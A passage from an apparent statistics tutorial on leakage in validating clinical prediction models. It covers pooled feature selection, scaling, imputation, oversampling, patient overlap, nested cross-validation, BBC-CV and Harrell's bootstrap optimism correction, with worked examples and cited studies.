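- The 20 largest of 5,000 differences are all about 2.9 standard errors or more from zero, and they average 3.17.
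- In these 100 patients, the chosen features therefore differ between the groups by 3.17 × 0.2 = 0.63 standard deviations on average.

The model adds up the 20 features, after reversing the sign of any that are lower in diseased patients, and has no settings to tune. The groups' average totals differ by 20 × 0.63 = 12.7. The total has a standard deviation of √20 = 4.5 within each group, so the groups are 2.8 standard deviations apart. That corresponds to an AUC of Φ(2.8/√2), or about 0.98.

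Ten-fold cross-validation does not lower this AUC. In each fold the analyst works out the 20 signs again from 90 patients, but removing ten patients almost never reverses a difference of three standard errors, so all ten models are the same as the model fitted to everyone. The cross-validated AUC is also about 0.98, while the model's AUC on new patients would be 0.5. If the analyst instead picks the 20 features again in each fold, using only the 90 training patients, those features show no systematic difference in the other ten, and the cross-validated AUC averages 0.5.

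For n patients, half of them diseased, and k selected features whose differences average m standard errors, the leaky AUC is about Φ(m × √(2k/n)). Keeping 20 of 5,000 random features gives:

| Patients | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky cross-validated AUC | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

A thousand patients would be a large diagnostic study, and the leaky procedure would still report an AUC of 0.74 for noise.

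### Which steps matter, and at what sample size

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, separated the effect of pooled feature selection from that of pooled tuning. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 people with 50 noise features, selected some of the features, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy, which should have been 50%. One pipeline used a support vector machine with an elaborate feature search, and the other used logistic regression with the ten features that had the largest t-statistics.

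When both selection and tuning used everyone, the accuracy was far above 50% in small samples and still visibly above it with 1,000 people. Repeating both steps inside each fold removed the bias at every sample size. The informative cases lie between these:

| Feature selection | Tuning | Sample sizes at which accuracy was significantly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| On everyone | Inside each fold | All, for both pipelines |
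| Inside each fold | On everyone | 56% (support vector machine), 2% (logistic regression) |

Pooled feature selection therefore inflated accuracy much more than pooled tuning did. Vabalas and colleagues point out that their pipelines relied heavily on feature selection, and that tuning could matter more in a pipeline without it. Accuracy was also more inflated when there were more candidate features per person. The formula above predicts both patterns. For a model that adds up the best 10 of 50 noise features, it implies an apparent accuracy of about 71% with 100 people and 57% with 1,000.

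Vabalas and colleagues ran a second experiment in which ten of the 50 features carried real information. Properly estimated accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people. The leaky estimate did not follow that curve, and it often reached 100% with fewer than 60 people. Leakage like this would make the smallest published studies report the best results. They found that pattern in a survey of 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, where the correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70. Leakage is one plausible cause, but selective publication would produce the same pattern, since small studies with poor results are easy to leave unpublished.

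The effect also occurs in radiomics, which extracts large numbers of measurements from medical images. Like gene expression studies, radiomics studies typically have many measurements from few patients. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, compared selecting features before cross-validation with selecting them within each training fold. On ten radiomics datasets, selecting them beforehand gave AUCs up to 0.15 too high. He considered this a lower estimate, partly because he had tuned only a few settings.

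Selecting features on all the data inflates performance much less when a dataset has many more patients than features. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same cross-validation on 2,047 tabular datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features. The leaky selection made a negligible difference at typical proportions, but added an average of 0.018 to the AUC in the 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar average inflation of 0.019 after adding 150 to 300 noise features to each of eight datasets and keeping the best 25. The inflation was about 0.025 for logistic regression and only 0.007 for random forests, which can ignore many useless features. We can infer little from either average about a study with 60 patients and 2,000 genes.

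### Scaling and filling in missing values

Developers often rescale each predictor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they calculate the mean and standard deviation from all patients, including the test patients, then the test patients' predictor values, but not their outcomes, affect the training data. The effect is usually tiny, because adding the test patients barely changes a mean calculated from hundreds of people, and the same shift applies to patients with and without the disease.

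Roth tried nine variations of this kind of leakage, and none shifted the AUC by more than about 0.005. Sharma measured a change of −0.0001 for scaling and −0.001 for filling gaps with the median after deleting 20% of the values at random. The leaky version did slightly worse in both cases, but neither difference was statistically significant.

One exception is a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, with four batches of 60 records in which both the measurements and the share of diseased patients differed from batch to batch. Scaling on all the records gave an accuracy of 88.3%, and scaling inside each fold gave 82.5%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of what happens in practice. But batches that differ in both respects are common when a hospital's patients come from several clinics or scanners.

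Filling in missing values (imputation) is riskier when the method uses the outcome. Suppose an analyst replaces each missing blood value with the average among patients who have the same diagnosis, 5.1 for the diseased and 4.9 for the healthy. Every patient whose value was missing now has exactly 5.1 or 4.9, so a decision tree can determine their diagnosis from that number, even for test patients.

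Multiple imputation, the standard way to handle missing data in clinical research, fills each gap several times with random draws. It uses the outcome to do this, because leaving the outcome out would bias the estimated relationships between variables. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* that prediction has different requirements, because a new patient's outcome is unknown when the model makes its prediction. They recommend predicting each missing value from the other predictors alone and refitting the imputation equations in every bootstrap resample. The breast cancer study behind their tutorial, in which 22% of the 3,532 patients lacked at least one value, had done multiple imputation before bootstrapping.

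Target encoding uses the outcome more directly, replacing each category, such as a referring clinic, with its average outcome. Sharma added a random, useless categorical variable to each dataset and encoded it using all the outcomes, including those in the test set. The AUC of a logistic regression rose by 0.059 with about two records per category and by 0.006 with 50. In a category of two, a test patient's own diagnosis makes up as much as half of that patient's encoded value.

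### Oversampling rare cases

When few patients have the disease, developers sometimes balance the training data by copying the records of diseased patients or by generating artificial records with values between those of real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same patient's record end up in different folds.

Suppose a dataset has 20 diseased and 180 healthy patients, and the predictors are again pure noise. The developer copies each diseased patient until there are 180 diseased records, then runs five-fold cross-validation on a classifier that gives each record the diagnosis of its most similar training record. Each diseased patient now has nine identical records, so a diseased test record almost always has a copy in the training folds, and the classifier gets nearly all of them right. A healthy test record has no copy, and its nearest neighbour is one of about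 144 healthy or 20 diseased patients, so the classifier gets it right about 88% of the time. The average of the two rates is 94%. On new patients, the classifier would correctly classify 10% of the diseased and 90% of the healthy, an average of 50%.

Real data and other classifiers give less extreme results, but the direction is the same. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) compared the two orders on 15 radiomics datasets, using five-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times, and found high bias when oversampling came first. Sharma tested milder contamination by adding copies of a random 20% of the test records to the training data. The AUC rose by 0.026 for random forests and by 0.007 for logistic regression. Roth found the same dependence on flexibility across six algorithms. Decision trees, which can memorise individual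 patients, gained most from duplicated records, and naive Bayes, a very rigid method, gained least.

### Several images or visits from one patient

A patient may contribute dozens of scan slices, two eyes or several visits. A random split of images then puts the same patient in both the training and test sets, even though no image appears twice. With two eyes per patient and five folds, about 80% of test eyes have the patient's other eye in the training data. For a patient with 13 slices, the chance that a given test slice has none of the other 12 in the training data is about one in 244 million under the same five-fold split.

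In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured the effect of patient overlap on a public set of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained four neural networks twice, once with all of each patient's slices in the same fold and once with slices assigned to folds at random. Both splits had the same fold sizes and mix of tumour types. Balanced accuracy below is the share of correct answers for each tumour type, averaged over the three types, and the Brier score is summed over them.

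| Network | Balanced accuracy, patients kept together | Balanced accuracy, slices split at random | Brier score, patients kept together | Brier score, slices split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 0.105 | 0.039 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 0.099 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The gain was three to five points, which for ResNet50 cut the reported error by more than two thirds, from 6.1% to 1.8%. The random split also made the predicted probabilities look far more reliable than they were.

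To find out whether the patients themselves caused the gain, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and replaced some of the training slices with either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from different patients. Using the test patients' slices rather than other patients' raised ResNet50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in another, and DenseNet121's by 4.5 and 1.9 points. Only the 5.9-point gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which patients are in the test fold. The experiment also can't separate recognising a patient from recognising that patient's scanner or anatomy.

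The inflation can be much larger when the disease is harder to see. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues in which randomly splitting MRI slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 percentage points when small tiles from one patient appear in both training and validation folds. Recognising patients can raise measured accuracy much more for a network that can barely detect early Alzheimer's disease than for one that already classifies 94% of tumours correctly.

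Even a small inflation in measured accuracy can mislead developers about which design is better. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) used 27,558 images of single blood cells from about 200 patient slides. The network's accuracy was 97.1% when the images were split by cell and 95.6% when each slide's images were kept together, a gap within the variation between training runs. But all eight networks tested were less accurate with slides kept together, and several apparent improvements disappeared. One change to the final layer had seemed to raise accuracy on images from another site by 7.0 points, but with slides kept together the gain was 1.8 points, with a variation between runs of 5.5 points.

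Images from the same patient often end up in both the training and test sets. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, traced 201 test images in a popular brain-tumour benchmark to their original patients, and 192 of them had another slice from the same patient in the training set. A review of dental X-ray models, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting their data by patient.

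Splitting the data by patient isn't always right, because the split should match how doctors will use the model. Baygin and colleagues point out that a model meant to interpret later brain recordings from a known patient can reasonably be trained on that patient's earlier ones. A model meant to diagnose new patients should not be trained on any recordings from the patients used to test it.

### The correct order of steps

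All these faults have the same remedy. The developer splits the patients first, and then carries out every step that learns from data on the training patients alone:

```
assign each patient, with all their images and visits, to one of K folds

for each fold k:
    test  = patients in fold k
    train = all other patients

    fit the imputation on train, without the outcome; apply it to train and test
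    fit the scaling on train; apply it to train and test
    choose the features on train; keep the same features in test
    oversample rare cases in train only
    fit the model on train
    score the model on test

report the average of the K scores
repeat the steps from imputation to model fitting on all patients
    to build the final model
```

Test patients go through the imputation, scaling and feature list one at a time, after everything is fixed, as future patients would. The test fold also keeps its natural share of diseased patients.

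Developers can check a pipeline for leakage by shuffling the outcomes between patients and rerunning every step. An average AUC well above 0.5 over many shuffles means that outcomes are leaking. All images from one patient have to keep the same label, because a network gains nothing from recognising a patient if each image has its own random label. The check can miss leakage through scaling, since shuffling also breaks any connection between batch and disease.

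Any tuning also belongs inside the loop, on the training patients of that fold.

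## Nested cross-validation and a cheaper bootstrap alternative

To tune inside the loop, developers run a second cross-validation on the training patients of each fold. This arrangement, called nested cross-validation, goes back to a 1974 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone. Some people were suspicious of it because every patient ends up in both training and test sets. Baumann and Baumann (2014) recount in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the activity of molecules, that one commentator jokingly compared Stone's use of statistics to the performer Uri Geller's apparent metal bending.

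### The two loops

The outer loop holds out patients for scoring. The inner loop tunes on the rest:

```
divide all patients into K outer folds

for each outer fold k:
    test  = patients in fold k
    train = all other patients

    divide train into L inner folds
    for each configuration m:
        for each inner fold j:
            run the whole pipeline with m on train without fold j
            score the result on fold j
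        inner score of m = average of its L scores

    winner = configuration with the best inner score
    run the pipeline with the winner on all of train
    outer score k = score of that model on test

report the average of the K outer scores

tune once more by cross-validation on all patients
fit the winning configuration to all patients and release that model
```

In each outer round, the developers choose the winning configuration before they score it on the test patients. Its inner score may be partly due to luck, but only luck with the training patients. In the earlier example, all 50 configurations have a true AUC of 0.75. The best inner score averages well above 0.75 in every round, but the outer score averages about 0.75 because each round produces only one outer score and nobody picks the highest.

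Developers lose this protection if they run nested cross-validation separately for several algorithms and report the one with the best outer score. The reported score is then the highest of several, which biases it upward again. Boulesteix and Strobl found that most of the bias in their colon data came from choosing among methods, so the choice of algorithm belongs in the inner loop with every other setting.

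With ten outer folds, the rounds may pick ten different configurations, and the developers release none of the ten models. They get the released model by tuning on all the patients, as they would have without nesting, so nesting changes only the reported score. Varma and Simon describe tuning as one more step of the training algorithm, which takes in a dataset and returns a single classifier. Nested cross-validation is then ordinary cross-validation of that longer algorithm, and it estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including tuning.

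Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) give an example with two analysts in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. One tunes a support vector machine over three values of a setting and the other over seventeen, and both end up with the same value and hence the same final model. Their nested scores will generally differ because each score reflects the search that produced the model. Krstajic and colleagues conclude that a nested score describes the model and the selection procedure together, so a report of the score should also describe the folds, the repeats and the range of settings.

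### The cost

The inner loops require K × L × M model fits for K outer folds, L inner folds and M configurations. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations, that is 2,500 fits. Refitting the best configuration in each outer fold adds 10, and building the final model adds 5 × 50 + 1 = 251, for a total of 2,761. If each fit takes a minute, the whole procedure takes about 46 hours, compared with about four without nesting.

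The extra computing time matters little for a logistic regression on 200 patients, which takes a fraction of a second to fit. It matters more for slow models, long lists of configurations or repeated splits. Krstajic and colleagues used ten folds in both loops and repeated each loop 50 times, which requires 250,000 inner fits per configuration. Few imaging researchers use nesting. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas* (a 2024 review) covers 55 papers, only five of which used it.

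Some statisticians also use "nested cross-validation" for a different scheme, which resamples an entire cross-validation to put an interval around its estimate. Cao and Stringer (2026) do so in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*.

### Why the estimate can be too low

The outer models learn from fewer patients than the released model does, so they usually perform slightly worse. For linear regression with normally distributed predictors, the formula from Rosset and Tibshirani that appeared earlier simplifies to an expected error of σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) on new patients. With 100 patients and a noise variance of 1, it gives:

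| Patients used for fitting | Error with 10 coefficients | Error with 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the released model) | 1.112 | 2.020 |
| 90 (ten folds) | 1.127 | 2.282 |
| 80 (five folds) | 1.145 | 2.724 |

Five-fold cross-validation overstates the error by about 3% with 10 coefficients and by 35% with 50. This pessimism depends on how quickly the model is still improving as patients are added, which developers rarely know. The inner models train on even fewer patients. With 200 patients and ten folds in both loops, they train on 162, and the best penalty for 162 patients may be a little too strong for 200.

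More outer folds reduce this pessimism. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the most folds, training each model on all patients but one. An AUC cannot be calculated from a single test patient, so analysts pool the n predictions, each from a different model, and calculate one AUC from them. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) show in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* that this pooling can make the AUC much too low.

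Their toy example has 20 patients, five of them diseased. When a diseased patient is left out, 4 of the remaining 19 are diseased, or 21%. When a healthy patient is left out, 5 of the remaining 19 are diseased, or 26%. A model with no useful predictors gives everyone roughly the share of diseased patients in its training data. It therefore predicts about 21% for each diseased patient and 26% for each healthy one, ranking the healthy patients as more likely to be diseased. The pooled AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, a penalised version that pulls predictions towards the average.

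Geroldinger and colleagues then simulated datasets of 50 or 100 patients. In the worst setting, the pooled leave-one-out AUC for ridge regression was 0.274 too low on average, and the bias for the two other kinds of logistic regression was about a quarter as large. They found the same pattern in real data on 198 people, 29 of whom had diabetes, with waist-hip ratio and sex as predictors. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for the other two. Every other resampling method gave the three similar AUCs, so rejecting ridge regression based on the leave-one-out result would have been unjustified.

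*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) examines the same flaw. A dummy model that ignores the predictors and outputs the negative of the average outcome in its training data gets a perfect leave-one-out AUC of 1 on any dataset. Realistic models instead pull their predictions towards that average, which lowers their AUC. On random data, penalised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, while random forests, which depend less on the training average, had 0.48. The flaw also affects tuning by making weakly penalised models look better than strongly penalised ones.

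To fix this, Austin and colleagues drop one random training patient in each round, chosen from the opposite class to the held-out patient, which keeps the share of diseased patients in the training set constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of penalised logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. When they reanalysed published medical models, the change was much smaller, ranging from 0.005 for preterm birth to 0.021 for one model of chronic fatigue syndrome.

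A simpler way to avoid the problem is to calculate the AUC within each fold and average the results, because any shift in a model's predictions then applies to all the patients it ranks. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend five-fold cross-validation with many repeats, bootstrap methods, or leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one diseased and one healthy patient at a time. Leave-pair-out requires fitting 2,500 models for 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. The Brier score does not have this problem, because each patient contributes a separate squared error. Geroldinger and colleagues found that its leave-one-out estimate was nearly unbiased in their simulations.

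### How well nesting works

Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on the same kind of no-signal data that had produced their misleadingly low 37.8% error. They tuned the shrunken centroids classifier inside an outer leave-one-out loop. The nested error averaged 54.2%, about 4 points above the true error of 50.0%, while the earlier estimate was about 12 points below it.

They attributed the remaining gap to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but on data without signal, a classifier trained on any number of patients has an error of 50%. The leave-one-out imbalance is a more likely cause. Removing one patient leaves 19 in that patient's class and 20 in the other. The average over 19 patients is slightly noisier, so it tends to lie farther from any new patient, and the classifier leans towards the wrong class for the removed patient. For a simple nearest-average classifier on 6,000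 noise genes, this effect alone would produce a leave-one-out error of about 62%.

Varma and Simon also simulated data in which ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes by one standard deviation. For the tuned support vector machine, the nested cross-validation estimate of error averaged 35.3%, while the true error averaged 32.0%. Here, training on one fewer patient may explain part of the gap.

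A nested cross-validation score can be right on average and still be imprecise. Krstajic and colleagues ran nested cross-validation 50 times on 79 chemical compounds, predicting whether each one crosses the blood–brain barrier. Only the random division into folds changed between runs, yet the estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%. They recommend repeating the procedure many times and averaging the results. This evens out the variation between splits, but the small sample still leaves a sampling error of about four percentage points when the error rate is near 17%.

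The uncorrected score can look more stable than a nested one. The highest of 50 independent scores varies only about half as much from dataset to dataset as any single score does, because some configuration nearly always scores high by chance. But the uncorrected score is still too high on average. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that nesting removes this inflation but increases variance, and that the inflation is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds.

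Developers can influence the variance of the error estimate through the outer loop. When Baumann and Baumann varied the size of both loops' test sets on simulated data with 80 cases, the outer loop's design mainly affected how much the estimated error varied, while the inner loop's design mainly affected how good the selected models were.

### When choosing a classifier doesn't require nesting

Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that nesting is usually not worth the effort when the only goal is to pick an algorithm, although Cawley had earlier shown, with Talbot, how badly tuning can overfit. Their argument relies on the earlier point that the ranking of algorithms doesn't change if all their scores are inflated by the same amount.

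They took 115 datasets with two outcome classes and split each in half six times. On one half they chose among classification algorithms, once by five-fold nested cross-validation and once by "flat" cross-validation, which uses the best tuning score directly. They then measured the chosen algorithms' accuracy on the other half.

| | Three strongest algorithms | All 12 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and nested chose the same algorithm | 71% | 62% |
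| Agreement expected from random choice | 33% | 8% |
| Same choice, datasets with at least 2,000 cases | 80% | 71% |

When the two methods disagreed, the difference in accuracy was typically smaller than the error in the nested estimate, which Wainer and Cawley used as their threshold for a difference too small to matter. Comparing algorithms was still worthwhile, because always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, reduced accuracy by more than that threshold.

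Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with at most three hyperparameters each, and they are less confident in this advice when the algorithms being compared have very different numbers of hyperparameters. They cite Cawley and Talbot's flexible kernel classifier, which has a separate width for every predictor, as a case where flat cross-validation chose badly. In their own comparison, gradient boosting, which had one more hyperparameter than its two closest rivals, ranked first on flat scores and third on nested scores. Researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another therefore can't rely on the flat ranking.

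The advice also doesn't cover the score itself, which diagnostic studies nearly always report. Wainer and Cawley agree that the flat score is too high, so a team that picks its algorithm by flat cross-validation still needs an uninflated estimate of how the whole search performs, especially when it has few patients and many configurations.

### Resampling the predictions instead of the patients' data

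Nesting is expensive because it repeats the model fitting in order to repeat the selection. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, found a way to repeat only the selection. They call it bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, or BBC-CV:

1. Cross-validate all M configurations on the same folds, and store every out-of-fold prediction in a table with a row for each patient and a column for each configuration.
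2. Draw n rows from the table with replacement. A patient's predictions from all configurations stay together.
3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that configuration on the out-of-bag patients, whose rows were not in the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the out-of-bag scores.

The released model is the same as before: the configuration that wins on the full table, fitted to all patients.

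Suppose a team has 200 patients and 50 configurations, and configuration 17 has the highest AUC on the full table, 0.82. A bootstrap draw contains about 127 different patients and leaves out about 73, the out-of-bag patients. In the first draw, configuration 17 might win with 0.84 and score 0.76 on the out-of-bag patients. In the second, configuration 5 might win with 0.83 and score 0.74. Each winner was partly lucky with the patients in its draw, and scoring it on the out-of-bag patients removes that luck. The average out-of-bag AUC over 1,000 draws might be 0.75, which the team would report instead of 0.82.

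If one configuration is so much better than the rest that it scores best in every bootstrap draw, selecting it adds no optimism to correct, and the result is nearly identical to the ordinary cross-validated score. With ten folds, the whole procedure takes 501 model fits, compared with 5,011 for nested cross-validation with ten outer and nine inner folds.

A direct bootstrap would rerun the entire tuning procedure on each resampled dataset. With 500 resamples, that would take about 250,000 fits. It would also cause leakage by putting copies of the same patient into different inner folds. BBC-CV avoids this leakage because it finishes cross-validation before resampling. However, it corrects only for the bias from selecting the best configuration. If the developers chose genes using all the patients before cross-validation, the stored predictions are already biased, and resampling them cannot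 remove that bias.

Other work suggests that a bootstrap should include the selection step. In a simulation in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a bootstrap that repeated the choice among 100 candidates in each resample left 0.020 of optimism in the C-statistic, compared with 0.052 for a bootstrap that ignored the choice.

### How BBC-CV compares with nesting

Tsamardinos and colleagues first simulated predictions for 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations, without fitting any models. The uncorrected accuracy estimate for the selected configuration was up to 0.17 too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased at every sample size. BBC-CV gave lower estimates than nested cross-validation, by 0.013 on average and by at most 0.034, which occurred with 20 cases.

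The estimates are lower partly because each draw contains only about 63% of the patients. Choices based on fewer patients are more often poor, so the configurations chosen in the draws are on average slightly worse than the one chosen on the full table. Underestimating performance is safer than overestimating it, and the error shrank quickly as the number of cases grew.

They then fitted more than 135 million models to samples from nine real datasets, with 610 configurations for each sample. BBC-CV and nested cross-validation both estimated AUC with low bias, though results varied between datasets. BBC-CV mostly underestimated AUC a little. Nested cross-validation overestimated it by about 0.03 on two of the datasets with 40 cases.

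Tsamardinos and colleagues also state that BBC-CV has a lower variance than nesting, but their experiments focus on bias and computing time, so this claim has less evidence behind it. A clearer advantage is that developers can use the saved time to repeat the cross-validation with new folds. Ten repeats of BBC-CV take about as long as one nested run. With 40 or more cases, the repeats usually produced a better final model than nesting did, because averaging over ten divisions of the data makes the choice of configuration more reliable. When a patient has several predictions or images, each bootstrap sample must include all of them or none.

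Pooling predictions from different folds causes the same problem here as in leave-one-out cross-validation, because the AUC is meaningful only if the models' scores are on a common scale. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend keeping class proportions similar across folds, which removes most of the problem.

An earlier method by Tibshirani and Tibshirani also avoids refitting, but it is much less reliable. In each fold, it subtracts the lowest error of any configuration from the error of the configuration that performed best overall. It then adds the average difference to the best configuration's overall error. In small folds, some configuration nearly always has zero error by chance. With one patient per fold and many configurations, the correction therefore doubles the error, so an error of 70% would become 140%. In the simulations, this method was too optimistic with 20 to 40 cases and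 too pessimistic with 60 or more.

BBC-CV has begun to appear in diagnostic research. *A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* (2024) describes a plan to use it on the full data if the separate validation set proved too small to show a difference. It is also the default correction in JADBio, a commercial tool that builds models automatically. *Just Add Data* (2022), which describes the tool, presents the correction as a replacement for an external test set, provided that new patients come from the same population as the training data. That condition is hard to meet in medicine, and several of the method's developers have a commercial interest in JADBio.

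### Faster versions

Tsamardinos and colleagues also used the stored predictions to save time during tuning. After each fold, their program resamples the predictions collected so far and drops any configuration that does worse than the current best in more than 99% of the resamples. With 500 cases, this typically cut the number of model fits by a factor of two to five, with little or no loss in the final model's performance. With 100 cases or fewer, it often dropped over 95% of the configurations after the first fold or two, and in the worst case the final model's performance fell by 9%. They advise collecting at least 50 out-of-fold predictions before dropping any configurations.

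A later version speeds up the correction itself. In *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) replace the table of patients with a table of each configuration's score on each fold. They resample the folds and score the best configuration from each draw on the folds that draw missed. With 1,000 patients and ten folds, each draw handles ten rows instead of 1,000. In their timings, this was 10 to 100 times faster than the original, and the two versions gave lower confidence limits of nearly equal quality on simulated data and 11 real datasets. The time saved is small compared with the time spent fitting models, unless there are very many configurations.

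Scoring within folds also removes the need for a common scale, but the method needs enough folds, because a draw that includes every fold leaves nothing to score the winner on. With ten folds, a draw misses about 3.5 on average and almost never includes all ten. With five folds, about one draw in 26 includes every fold.

Paraschakis and colleagues justify both versions only for searches with a fixed list of configurations, such as a grid or a random sample. In Bayesian optimisation, earlier scores on the same patients determine which configurations enter the table. Resampling the finished table repeats the final choice but not the search that led to it, and it is unclear how much bias this leaves. Nested cross-validation reruns the search in every outer fold, so it also covers adaptive searches.

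## Harrell's bootstrap optimism correction, step by step

Harrell's method resamples the patients and rebuilds the model on each resample, whereas BBC-CV resamples finished predictions. It scores each rebuilt model on its own resample and then on the original patients, and subtracts the average drop from the apparent performance. All the patients can still be used to build the final model.

Bradley Efron published the underlying estimate of optimism in 1983, and the same year he and Gail Gong wrote an introductory article on the bootstrap and cross-validation. Frank Harrell, Kerry Lee and Daniel Mark brought the correction to clinical researchers in a 1996 tutorial on prognostic models. Names vary in the literature, and *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2020) lists the "Efron-Gong" method separately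 from Harrell's. Most clinical studies that validate a model by bootstrapping use Harrell's version, according to *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2020).

### The algorithm

```
run the whole pipeline on all n patients to build the final model
apparent = score of the final model on the same n patients

repeat B times:
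    draw n patients with replacement from the original n
    run the whole pipeline on the drawn patients to build a new model
    boot = score of the new model on the drawn patients
    orig = score of the new model on the original n patients
    difference = boot - orig

optimism  = average of the B differences
corrected = apparent - optimism
```

As a formula, where b numbers the bootstrap samples:

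corrected performance = apparent performance − (1/B) × Σ (boot_b − orig_b)

The developers release the model from the first line and discard the B others. The formula also works for the Brier score, where lower is better. The differences are then usually negative, so subtracting them raises the score.

Suppose a model has an apparent AUC of 0.85, and the developers draw five bootstrap samples:

| Bootstrap sample | AUC on the sample itself | AUC on the original patients | Difference |
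|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The estimated optimism is 0.06, so the corrected AUC is 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79.

Five samples show the arithmetic but are far too few in practice, because the differences usually vary much more than they do here. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500, although they cite earlier work in which 200 gave a precise estimate.

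### Why the difference estimates optimism

Developers can't calculate optimism directly because they don't have data on the whole population. The bootstrap creates a version of the problem in which they can, by treating the original patients as the population:

| | Real study | Bootstrap version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All patients of this kind | The original n patients |
| Sample | The original n patients | A bootstrap sample of n patients |
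| Apparent performance | Final model's score on the original patients | New model's score on its bootstrap sample |
| Performance in the population | Unknown | New model's score on the original patients |

The method treats the original sample as if it were the population, and each bootstrap sample as if it were the original sample. It assumes that a pipeline overfits n patients drawn from the original sample about as much as it overfits n patients drawn from the population. This assumption is only approximately true.

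Least-squares regression shows how good the approximation can be. With 1,000 patients, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the average training error is 0.99 and the average error on new patients is 1.010, as calculated earlier. The bootstrap treats the final model's predictions as the true means and its residuals, which have a variance of 0.99, as the noise. The formula 2σ²p/n then gives an optimism of about 2 × 0.99 × 10/1,000 = 0.0198. Adding that to the training error gives 1.0098, very close to the actual 1.010.

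The new models' average score on the original patients, 0.80 in the example with five samples, is still too optimistic, though some software prints it as the "simple bootstrap". In the regression example, this figure would be an error of about 0.99 × (1 + 10/1,000), or 1.000, which corrects only half of the optimism. The original patients are easier to predict than new ones because the bootstrap treats the patterns that the final model fitted in their noise as real. This makes both of a new model's scores look better by a similar amount, so Harrell's method cancels most of the effect by subtracting one from the other.

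A second problem is that a bootstrap sample contains, on average, about 63% of the original patients, so the new model's score on the original patients is not a test on unseen data. The .632 estimators, covered in the next section, deal with this overlap by using the out-of-bag patients, those left out of the bootstrap sample.

### The GUSTO-I heart attack data

Methodologists often test validation methods on data from GUSTO-I, an international trial that compared four clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, used data from the 2,188 patients in the trial's West region, 135 of whom died within 30 days. They fitted two logistic regression models to predict death, so both are prognostic.

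The smaller model has eight yes-or-no predictors, such as age over 65, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and shock. The larger one has 17, including height, weight, smoking and family history. Takano and colleagues corrected both with 1,000 bootstrap samples:

| Model | Deaths per predictor | Apparent AUC | Optimism | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predictors | 16.9 | 0.819 | 0.010 | 0.809 |
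| 17 predictors | 7.9 | 0.832 | 0.021 | 0.811 |

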